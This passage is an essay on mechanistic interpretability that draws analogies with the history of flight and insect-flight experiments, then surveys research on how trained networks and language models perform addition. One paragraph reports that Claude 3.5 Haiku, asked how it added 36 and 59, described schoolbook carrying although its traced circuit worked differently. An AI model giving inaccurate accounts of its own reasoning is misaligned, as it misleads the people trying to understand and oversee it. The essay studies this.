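The paper's history is less well supported. Hayes and Ford say that nobody discovered the aerofoil in nature, because a bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. Yet Lilienthal, whom they list among the copiers, based his curved wings on birds, measured them, and published tables that the Wrights used. Hayes and Ford have better support for their claim that aerodynamics advanced rapidly only once it had artificial wings for controlled experiments.

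In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Blay Whitby (1997) wanted a theory that AI lacked, one that would explain intelligence without direct reference to humans or machines, just as aerodynamics explains flight without depending on birds. Such a theory can also explain the natural case, and Whitby gives soaring as an example. In the 1920s, many biologists still believed that birds could climb without flapping because the sun heated air trapped in their hollow wing bones. In 1928 a glider pilot climbed in a column of rising warm air, which showed that soaring could be explained without hollow bones.

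Hayes and Ford also thought human conversation might always be out of reach for machines, and Whitby thought a machine would probably never pass Turing's test. But people now often fail to tell a language model's writing from a person's. The models learned to write this way through imitation, since pre-training rewards them for predicting what a human writer put next, so the warning against imitation has turned out to be poor advice about how to build AI.

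But the ornithopter builders copied a mechanism, flapping, and hoped that flight would follow, whereas developers of language models set human behaviour as the target and left the mechanism to the training process. This method's success therefore does not show that the models contain a human mechanism.

Ford later went further, suggesting in talks on AI and flight that laws of thought may apply to any reasoner, whether human, machine or both working together, as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. On this view, computation might be to thought what air is to a wing. Ford traced the idea to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, and before him to Leibniz and Ramon Llull. If the idea is right, interpretability researchers should look for these laws and expect to recognise some of them from the study of people.

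### A bird, a balloon and a brain

The same history can also support comparing AI with brains. One online essayist asks how somebody who had just seen the Wrights fly could have described the machine to people who knew only birds and airships. Calling it a small, fast airship would have misled them, but they would have understood the important thing if told that it had wings, even though the wings had no feathers and did not fold. In the essay, an artificial neural network is to a brain as an aeroplane is to a bird, and the airship stands for hand-written programs such as the older chess engines. The essayist admits that brains lack the neat layers of artificial networks and probably learn by another procedure, but considers these differences as unimportant as the aeroplane's lack of feathers. The feature that corresponds to wings is a large web of simple units whose connections change with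 experience.

This view is closer to Hayes and Ford's than it looks. An airship floats because it weighs less than the air it displaces, while birds and aeroplanes must keep a wing moving through the air. Both sides can therefore agree that the aeroplane shares a principle with the bird but has a different mechanism. They disagree about which features of human thought correspond to the wing and which to the feathers. The history of flight can't settle that. Engineers have flown and measured wings of many shapes, and have flown aircraft without beaks, so they know that the shape of a wing matters and a beak doesn't. Nobody has run equivalent tests for most features of human thought.

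*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that machines need not work like their natural counterparts. For example, a neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after it fires. Somebody who knew only brains might think this limit applied to any small computing element, but a transistor can switch 800 billion times a second. The page concludes that once people know how a machine works, most facts about its natural counterpart are irrelevant, though a footnote acknowledges that birds can still teach people something about aerodynamics. This is a good reason not to assume that a model resembles a person, but a weaker reason to assume that it doesn't, because the page also says that nobody knows how modern AI systems work inside.

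In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Soumya Banerjee (2025) recommends that AI designers borrow from human cognition where it helps and depart from it elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs very well without human-like reasoning, but people find human-like reasoning easier to follow, which helps when a system advises a doctor or a court. Banerjee's advice is sensible for someone who can still choose the design, but an interpretability researcher has to work with whatever procedures training has produced, even if a more human-like model would have been easier to read.

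### What mechanical insects revealed

Hayes and Ford treat aerodynamics as the general theory that explains any wing, but the version engineers had developed for aeroplanes, which describes a wing moving steadily through the air, did not explain insect flight. To apply that version to a flapping wing, researchers divide the stroke into instants, calculate the force on a wing moving steadily at each instant's speed and angle, and add up the results. Michael Dickinson, a biologist then at Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *Fly Like a Fly* that this method works fairly well for birds but "fails miserably" for insects.

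The Cambridge zoologist Charles Ellington had demonstrated the failure in 1984. He reasoned that if the greatest lift the method allows is less than the weight of a hovering insect, the method must be leaving something out. In most of the cases he surveyed, the calculated lift fell short. The error came from the method's simplifying assumption that the force at each moment does not depend on what the air was doing the moment before. The fundamental equations of fluid motion were not in doubt.

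The source of the missing lift was hard to find by studying live insects. A fruit fly is two or three millimetres long and beats its wings about 200 times a second. According to Popular Science (2002), even the smallest sensors would not fit on its wing, and Dickinson thought no computer could calculate the forces. Ellington and Dickinson each built an enlarged copy of an insect instead.

A larger wing does not automatically behave like a small one, because air is effectively stickier at the scale of a fly. To reproduce the flow, the copy must have the same shape and pattern of motion as the original, and also the same Reynolds number,

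Re = ρ × U × L / η,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, U the speed of the wing, L its size and η the viscosity of the fluid. The number compares the inertia of the moving fluid with the effect of its viscosity. In the same air, a copy ten times as large must therefore move at a tenth of the speed. Its wingtips also have ten times as far to go, so each beat takes a hundred times as long. For a hawkmoth, which beats its wings about 25 times a second, that comes to four seconds a beat.

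Ellington's "flapper" was a mechanical hawkmoth with a 40-inch wingspan. Each beat took about three seconds, according to Ellington, quoted in Discover. Smoke released at the front edge of the wing made the airflow visible. On the downstroke, the air rolled up into a vortex, a tight whirl, along the top of the front edge, and the low pressure inside it pulled the wing upwards. On an aeroplane's wing at a similarly steep angle, the vortex would grow and break away, and the wing would stall and lose lift. On the flapper, the vortex spiralled outwards towards the wingtip, and this outward flow drained air from it and stopped it from growing too large.

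Ellington and three colleagues reported the vortex in 1996, after seeing it on real hawkmoths and the flapper. Van den Berg and Ellington (1997), in *The vortex wake of a "hovering" model hawkmoth*, found that the vortex left the wing at about 75% of the wing's length. From the size and speed of the rings of air in the wake, they estimated that average lift during the downstroke was about 1.5 times the moth's weight. If the downstroke takes half of each beat, the downstroke provides about three-quarters of the lift needed to hover. The group estimated that the vortex accounts for about two-thirds of the lift required during the downstroke.

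Dickinson's copy, "robofly", had Plexiglas wings 25 centimetres long, and six motors drove them through a tank of mineral oil. The oil made the forces large enough for sensors at the base of the wings to record throughout the stroke. At a fixed Reynolds number, the force on a wing is proportional to η²/ρ, whatever the wing's size. If the oil is 5,000 times as viscous as air and 700 times as dense, the force on the copy is about 36,000 times the force on the fly.

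In *Wing Rotation and the Aerodynamic Basis of Insect Flight* (1999), Dickinson, Lehmann and Sane attribute the performance of insects to three mechanisms. Delayed stall, the effect that Ellington's group had found, acts while the wing sweeps through the air. The other two act as the wing flips over at the end of each stroke. In rotational circulation, the turning wing gains lift much as a tennis ball does from backspin. In wake capture, the wing recovers some energy from the air that its last stroke set moving. The force record showed two peaks around each reversal, and the team tested what caused the first by changing when the wing turned. Lift increased when the wing turned before the reversal and decreased when it turned after. This causal intervention would not have been possible on a living fly.

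Robofly, a physical copy of a fly, helped researchers find something that the existing theory had missed. Hayes and Ford had argued that building a replica of a human is not a sensible approach, even for someone who wants to understand human intelligence. A replica worked well for studying insect flight, but it was a very selective one. Robofly had no muscles and could not fly. Its makers copied the shape and motion of the wings, which they suspected mattered, and replaced everything else with whatever was easiest to control and measure.

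After finding the vortex, researchers still had to explain why it stays in place. *The leading-edge vortex on a rotating wing changes markedly* describes two rival explanations. Ellington's group credited the flow along the hawkmoth's wing, while later experiments with a fruit-fly wing, at a much lower Reynolds number, suggested that the downward flow from the wingtip vortex was responsible. David Lentink and Dickinson described a more general relation in *Rotational accelerations stabilize leading edge vortices on revolving fly wings*. They calculated the Rossby number, which for a hovering wing is roughly its length divided by its average width, for more than 300 insects, birds, bats, spinning seeds and fish fins. The average was close to the fly's value of 3. In theory, many of these wings and fins should therefore be able to hold a stable vortex, and other researchers had already found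 one on several insects, a bat, a bird and a fish.

Once researchers knew that the wing's revolving motion mattered, they could ask whether the wing also had to flap. *Building a Better Housefly* (2009), by the journalist Boonsri Dickinson, reports a test in which Lentink and Michael Dickinson compared a flapping fly wing with one that spun like a helicopter blade. The two produced the same lift, but the spinning wing used half the energy. By copying flapping, the researchers had learned what kept the vortex in place, and they then found that a machine could do this without flapping.

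Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that people developed aeroplanes through trial and error and inspiration from nature. This work helped motivate aerodynamic theory, which then improved aircraft and explained more about how birds fly. Whitby says instead that working aircraft came from a better understanding of aerodynamic principles. The Wright brothers' careful measurements support Whitby up to a point, but the brothers flew before anyone had worked out the modern theory of lift. An aeroplane looks much less like a bird than robofly's wings look like a fly's, yet both machines advanced the theory. With both, experimenters could change one part at a time and measure the result.

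### Knowing when an explanation is right

Anyone could see whether a flying machine left the ground, so its builders could easily tell when it had failed. A successful flight could still mislead them about its cause, as Degen's hidden balloon misled Cayley.

Interpretability has no such test, because a language model keeps working even when researchers explain it wrongly. Researchers have to derive predictions from an explanation and check them against the model, and Hayes and Ford's complaint about Turing's judge applies to that check. If researchers find no discrepancy, the explanation may be right, or they may not have looked hard enough.

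Suppose an explanation gives the wrong prediction for 1% of inputs. A researcher who checks 100 inputs at random has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no error. With 500 inputs, the chance falls below 1%. But if the errors occur only with a kind of input the researcher never samples, such as prompts in another language, more checks of the same sort will never reveal them.

This difference makes any starting assumption more dangerous than it was for aircraft builders, because a bad one may survive for years. If people accept a familiar explanation on less evidence, as seems likely with models that write like people, the danger is greater for assumptions based on human thinking than for unfamiliar ones. An elegant general principle can also survive weak tests.

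### Laws of air and laws of thought

Ford's comparison works only if there are laws of thought to find. The laws of aerodynamics describe how air flows over every wing, whereas Boole's laws describe how to reason correctly, which reasoners don't always do. Both people and GPT-4, for example, break the probability rule that Ku and colleagues tested. Such a rule may still be useful, but departures from it need a separate explanation and may depend on the details of the mechanism.

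Banerjee doubts the analogy for a related reason. Well-understood physical laws constrain flight, while intelligence depends more on goals, values and contexts. Predicting a protein's shape and comforting a friend both take intelligence, but there may be no useful relation that explains how a system does both.

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, although the laws they expect concern how networks are trained. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, and they see complexity as the main obstacle. They compare a theory of training to physics and interpretability to biology. *Quick Paper Review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, describes the proposed theory as covering important aspects of deep learning but not all of it, and notes that many AI researchers are pessimistic about getting any such theory. Even a successful theory might explain how networks learn without providing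 laws that also apply to people, so it would not confirm Ford's idea.

Uncertainty about general laws is a reason to study particular mechanisms now rather than wait for a theory, but it isn't a reason to favour human mechanisms over others. The insect experiments also weaken the contrast with flight, because researchers already had the right equations and still needed a mechanical moth to learn which effects mattered.

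### When the machine is the thing to explain

The Wrights did not have to explain how a pigeon flies, so they could ignore any part of the bird they did not understand and build something else. Interpretability researchers are trying to explain the model itself, and they cannot do that by replacing its difficult parts with simpler ones.

They are more like air crash investigators, who use aerodynamics to rule out some explanations but also have to find out what happened in a particular aircraft. Similarly, a researcher can know a model's training objective without knowing how the model reached "Austin". This difference is a strong reason to study mechanisms, and it makes the usual lesson from flight much less applicable.

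However, the mechanisms to be explained are the model's own. Ellington built a mechanical hawkmoth to explain how hawkmoths fly. Assuming that a language model works like a person is closer to building a mechanical hawkmoth to explain how bats fly. The vortex did turn out to occur in bats too, and findings about people might likewise apply to language models, but researchers have to check that in the model itself.

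A better counterpart to the flapper would be a simplified copy of the model itself, such as the substitute that Lindsey and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a small network trained on a similar task. Ellington could use the Reynolds number to calculate how fast the flapper should move, but interpretability researchers have no comparable number they can use to ensure that a small network uses the same procedure as a large one.

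Interpretability researchers have a different advantage because they can study the original directly. As Simon and colleagues note, researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, and they can also alter the network. Dickinson needed a copy partly because no sensor would fit on a fly's wing. A simplified copy of a network may still make the measurements easier to understand, and researchers can then check whether the same intervention has the same effect in the original.

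### A machine that learned from its natural model

No aeroplane learned to fly from recordings of birds. If one had, its makers would have trained it on millions of hours of film until it could predict a bird's next movement and carry it out. It would flap, although no engineer had decided that it should. Watching it fly would not be enough to tell whether it had something like a bird's system of balance inside, or a large collection of remembered movements and rules for joining them together.

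Language models learn from text that contains people's conclusions and often the reasoning behind them, along with their mistakes and descriptions of how they feel. A model that tracks what the writer believes or wants should predict the next word better than one that doesn't. Training may therefore reproduce human patterns that no engineer copied. This gives researchers a reason, which aeroplane builders never had, to try human templates.

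Models could resemble people in what they write, the concepts they use, or the procedures they follow. They clearly reproduce many patterns in human writing, and the Dallas experiments support the claim that they also use at least one human concept. This evidence does not establish whether they reach their answers by human procedures. GPT-4's human-like errors about probability, for example, may simply come from errors in its training text.

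Training on human text thus makes a human-like mechanism more likely while making human-like behaviour weaker evidence for one. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have an internal state that works like anxiety, and the model then writes that it is anxious. Suppose also that it would write this 90% of the time if it had the state, and 80% of the time if it had only learned what people write in such situations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the state becomes

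0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The numbers are invented, but the observation would tell the researcher little whenever the two percentages are close. A more useful experiment would test a case where the two accounts predict different results. The researcher could find the activations that seem to carry the state, suppress them, and see whether the model changes decisions in which it never mentions anxiety. If the model had only learned the phrase, suppressing them should change what it writes about its feelings and little else.

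## Evidence from networks taken apart: how trained models add numbers

Children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5, carry 1, and add it to the tens. Language models train on many explanations of this method, so it is reasonable to guess that they use it too. Researchers can test this guess unusually well because they know every correct answer and can run a model on every pair of numbers in a range. They have made the most progress with networks small enough to take apart completely.

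### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, counting restarts at 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, called the modulus. Hours on a clock follow this rule with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. This one had one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes the information at each position.

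The network received each number as one of 113 arbitrary symbols, which showed neither the number's digits nor its place in the order. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. A memorised table could not have produced that rise, so the network had to contain some general procedure.

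A programmer would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead places the 113 numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so k sets how many times the whole sequence winds round. The network then adds angles, using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p,

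and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the frequencies in use. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A modulus of 7 keeps the arithmetic short. Take a = 3 and b = 5, which add up to 8, or 1 after wrapping round. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

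| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would lead its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60. A single circle works even less well with 113 numbers, because the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says this imprecision is why the same calculation is run on several circles at once. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours about −1.97.

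Repeating patterns in the activations first suggested this account, but they could not show that the network used them, so Nanda and colleagues examined the weights that turn the MLP's activations into scores. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced those weights with an error of under 0.55%. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth, so the formula was evidently a cleaner version of what the network was already doing.

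### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two similar transformers that added numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which adjusts to the input, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value. The difference matters because the formula for adding angles multiplies a cosine of a by a cosine of b, and ordinary attention can do this multiplication.

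Both networks arranged the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention seemed to add angles, a procedure named the clock. The one with fixed attention averaged the two numbers' points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. Zhong and colleagues, who named both procedures, called this one the pizza because the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the average.

On a clock face, the hours 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their average lies in the direction of 2. The hours 10 and 6 also add up to 4 after wrapping round, and their average lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its average on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore determine the sum from the line the average falls on, without multiplying.

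The method has a blind spot. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although these pairs have different sums. More generally, the average lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are farther apart on the circle, and this weakens the score:

score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7, the extra factor is 0.62 at frequency 1 and 0.22 at frequency 2. This lowers the correct answer's score from 2.00 to 0.85, which is still higher than the 0.34 of the next-best answers. For 4 + 4, which has the same answer, the extra factor is 1 and the score stays at 2.00, whereas a clock would give both sums the same score.

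Zhong and colleagues used that difference to tell the procedures apart. For each of the main circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. When they kept only one circle, the network was right 33% of the time and failed at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula implies. With three circles it was right 91% of the time, because each circle worked at some of the distances where the others failed.

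Other networks seemed to run both procedures side by side. Someone who had studied only the first network and concluded that all transformers add the same way would have been wrong about a closely related one.

### Looking for one procedure behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) began with a guess from number theory. The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us split a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller moduli. For example, since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. If dividing by 7 leaves 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If dividing by 13 leaves 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists for numbers up to 90.

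Networks do not seem to rely in general on splitting the modulus into its factors in this way. They did favour frequencies that divide the modulus, which fits this explanation. But many networks learned only one such frequency, together with others unrelated to the factors, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. Networks also learned to add with prime moduli, such as 59, which cannot be split into smaller factors.

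The team therefore loosened the theorem. In their revised account, each frequency gives higher scores to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle, rather than supplying an exact remainder. The network outputs the candidate that is in every group. In the table for a modulus of 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, and only 1 is in both groups.

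This account covers clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs with no attention at all. It also led to a prediction. If a network needs only enough circles to rule out the wrong candidates, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved a theorem about frequencies chosen at random. To have at least an even chance that the correct answer leads every rival by a tenth of its own score, it is enough to have about

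0.82 × ln(p)

frequencies, rounded up. That makes 4 for a modulus of 113 and only 12 for a modulus of a million. The team then trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies they found followed a logarithmic curve closely.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the clock and the pizza were ever different. They downloaded a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the shape that each group's activations made. In both networks it was a filled disc, as one would expect from averaging two points. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the mark of a pizza. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues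 concluded that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Nanda and colleagues had called their network fully reverse-engineered, and much of their account still holds, including the circles, the few frequencies and the final scores. The dispute is about the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. Even for a network this small, where every weight can be inspected, a well-tested account could still be wrong about one step.

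Going from the clock to the shared procedure is like going from a mechanism to a principle. The clock formula describes how particular parts of one network produce the answer. The shared procedure requires only that several coarse comparisons agree on a single candidate. It does not specify how a network makes those comparisons, just as the relation between lift and airspeed does not specify what a wing is made of. Researchers had to compare many networks to see which details were incidental, as Lentink and Dickinson did with hundreds of wings and fins.

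The principle is still modest, since all these networks learned the same task by similar methods. McCracken and colleagues also say they do not know why a second layer, or a trainable list of numbers for each symbol, reduces the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The small networks are a poor test of whether trained models add the way schoolbooks teach, because they were never given digits and so could not have added in columns. Language models, however, have been trained on plenty of schoolbook arithmetic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", using the same method researchers used to find the Dallas circuit.

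They found three main parallel paths. Two estimate the size of the answer, one more precisely than the other. In the rougher one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The third path finds the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, and the tens digit is correct even though no step carries a 1.

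The team then suppressed parts of the circuit. Without the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Without the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, since 6 + 6 is 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits, but both results support the idea that the model computes the last digit on a separate path.

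The schoolbook guess was partly right. Like many people, the model has memorised a table of single-digit sums. It needs the table partly because of how a feature of this kind works: it adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because they make 5. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would have to respond to at least one of those sums too, although neither makes 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide. However, the substitute model that the team used to find these features has the same limitation, so it may have made the table look tidier than it is.

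Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the circuit for this version of the question, they found the same features as in the plain sum. The model had given the explanation that people give in its training text, and it had learned this explanation separately from the method it used.

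A researcher who started from the human method and expected carrying could have asked the model and received a clear, confident confirmation. The correct answer would also have fit that expectation, since every sound method of addition gives 95. Only examining the model's internals showed that it added differently.

The model also used the last-digit features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and counting back gives 1959 as the year before the first volume, so the year can be found by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at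 which a measurement would end. A researcher testing a theory about how the model stores publication dates would probably not have looked for addition.

### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two other groups had studied addition in smaller models whose weights anyone can download, and their descriptions seem opposed. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J families and found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most correct answers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, as it does for 226 − 68, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to a last digit, or to whether the numbers are odd. The correct answer gets the highest score because many such rules each add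 a little to it. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but they counted a neuron as matched if as little as 60% of its activity fitted the rule. The labels are therefore approximate, and some neurons may do more than their labels describe.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for a number a are close to a combination of a itself and of

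cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, hence the name "generalised helix" for this shape. The circle with T = 10 represents the number's last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is even.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the right number's complete activations and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it was worse than a general statistical summary of the same size, so the models probably also represent numbers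 in ways the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the clock procedure, rotating the helices for a and b to make a helix for a + b. They have good evidence that GPT-J ends up with the helix for the sum, but less that it gets there by rotation, because the pizza procedure also ends with the sum on a circle.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave with a period of ten. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku broadly fits the bag of heuristics account, and they described the helix as a complementary view of the same process. They also found features that fit only the heuristics account, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, which has no regular period.

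The accounts still differ on how organised the process is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and treat the waves as part of a more complicated mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one algorithm with definite stages. To decide between them, researchers had to find out how individual neurons work together on the circles.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and small transformers add numbers by placing them on circles. It therefore seemed natural that Llama would rotate August halfway round a circle of twelve months.

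To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8 and adds 6 to get 14 in layer 18, and only later turns 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues took the activations that carry the result of "6+8=" and inserted them into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from a question about months into a plain sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model does represent the months as a circle, but the team could not find that circle where the addition happens.

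The expectation that failed here was based on dissected networks, not on psychology. It was right about circles and periodic waves but wrong about the period. A person could well answer the question as Llama does, by calling August the eighth month, so an expectation based on human reasoning would have been closer on the general method. It would have been further off on the details, since few people add 8 and 6 by combining waves.

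The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, uses 6 + 8 as an example in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. These remainders fix the last digit as 4, and the circles with longer periods are needed to distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

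Individually, many of these neurons look like heuristics. One, for example, responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. But within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the right place on the circle. So at least in this layer, simple rules combine into a general calculation, much as the loosened remainder theorem describes for small networks.

Some of the evidence is weaker. To change the model's answers by steering along the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the result. They did not study how 14 becomes February, the step where many errors arise. For month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct intermediate sum was present in 63% of their tests. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues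 that such a general circuit is a reason to trust the model with additions it has not seen, as long as the circuit controls the output. That condition matters because the model can contain the correct sum and still give the wrong answer.

Other work suggests that the circles are common but reveals less about how models use them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic representations of numbers in transformers, in language models with other designs and in older word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. It compares this similarity to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and octopuses, and attributes it to shared constraints from the training data and the way models split text into tokens. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that further training of Llama 3.1 8B sharpened the base-10 circles it already had. That model dates from 2024 and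 is much smaller than current leading models, which may add differently. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as still an open problem.

### Recognising the mathematics

Carrying was the wrong guess for the language models that researchers have examined this closely. Researchers found the better explanation by taking networks apart and comparing them, drawing on ideas they already had. Nanda and colleagues could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians have used them to analyse repeating patterns for two centuries. McCracken and colleagues started from an ancient theorem and relaxed it when it failed to fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

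Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use almost every frequency at once, which suggested a less orderly procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent disorder came from analyzing them with the wrong mathematics. Multiplication becomes addition if one writes each number as a power of a suitable base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 after wrapping round. When the paper's analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network was adding on circles, as the addition networks do.

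The solution was available because number theorists had worked it out long before anyone trained a neural network. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a system might represent a grudge or decide to give up on a task, and no complete list of inputs with correct answers to check against. If a circuit for such behaviour looked disorderly, researchers could not easily tell whether the model lacked a simple procedure or they were analysing the circuit in the wrong terms.

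## Tests with known answers: whether a wrong mechanism can pass

Researchers can check an interpretability method by trying it on a system they already understand. If it misleads them there, they have little reason to trust it on a language model.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this kind of check on the methods of neuroscience. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram, could record the state of every transistor at every moment, and could disable any part. They also knew the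 right answer, because electrical engineering students learn how such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with adders and small stores called registers.

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do once the region is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and breaking any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

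It would be misleading to call any of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the chip was designed by 1975 and the game came out in 1981. The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might need. Presumably one game's start-up code uses an operation that the other two don't. A different set of games would have produced a different list.

The experiment was a causal intervention, and its results were correct, since Donkey Kong does fail to start without those transistors. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a part needed for one behaviour is specialised for it. Someone who suppresses a feature in a language model and sees one behaviour disappear could make the same mistake.

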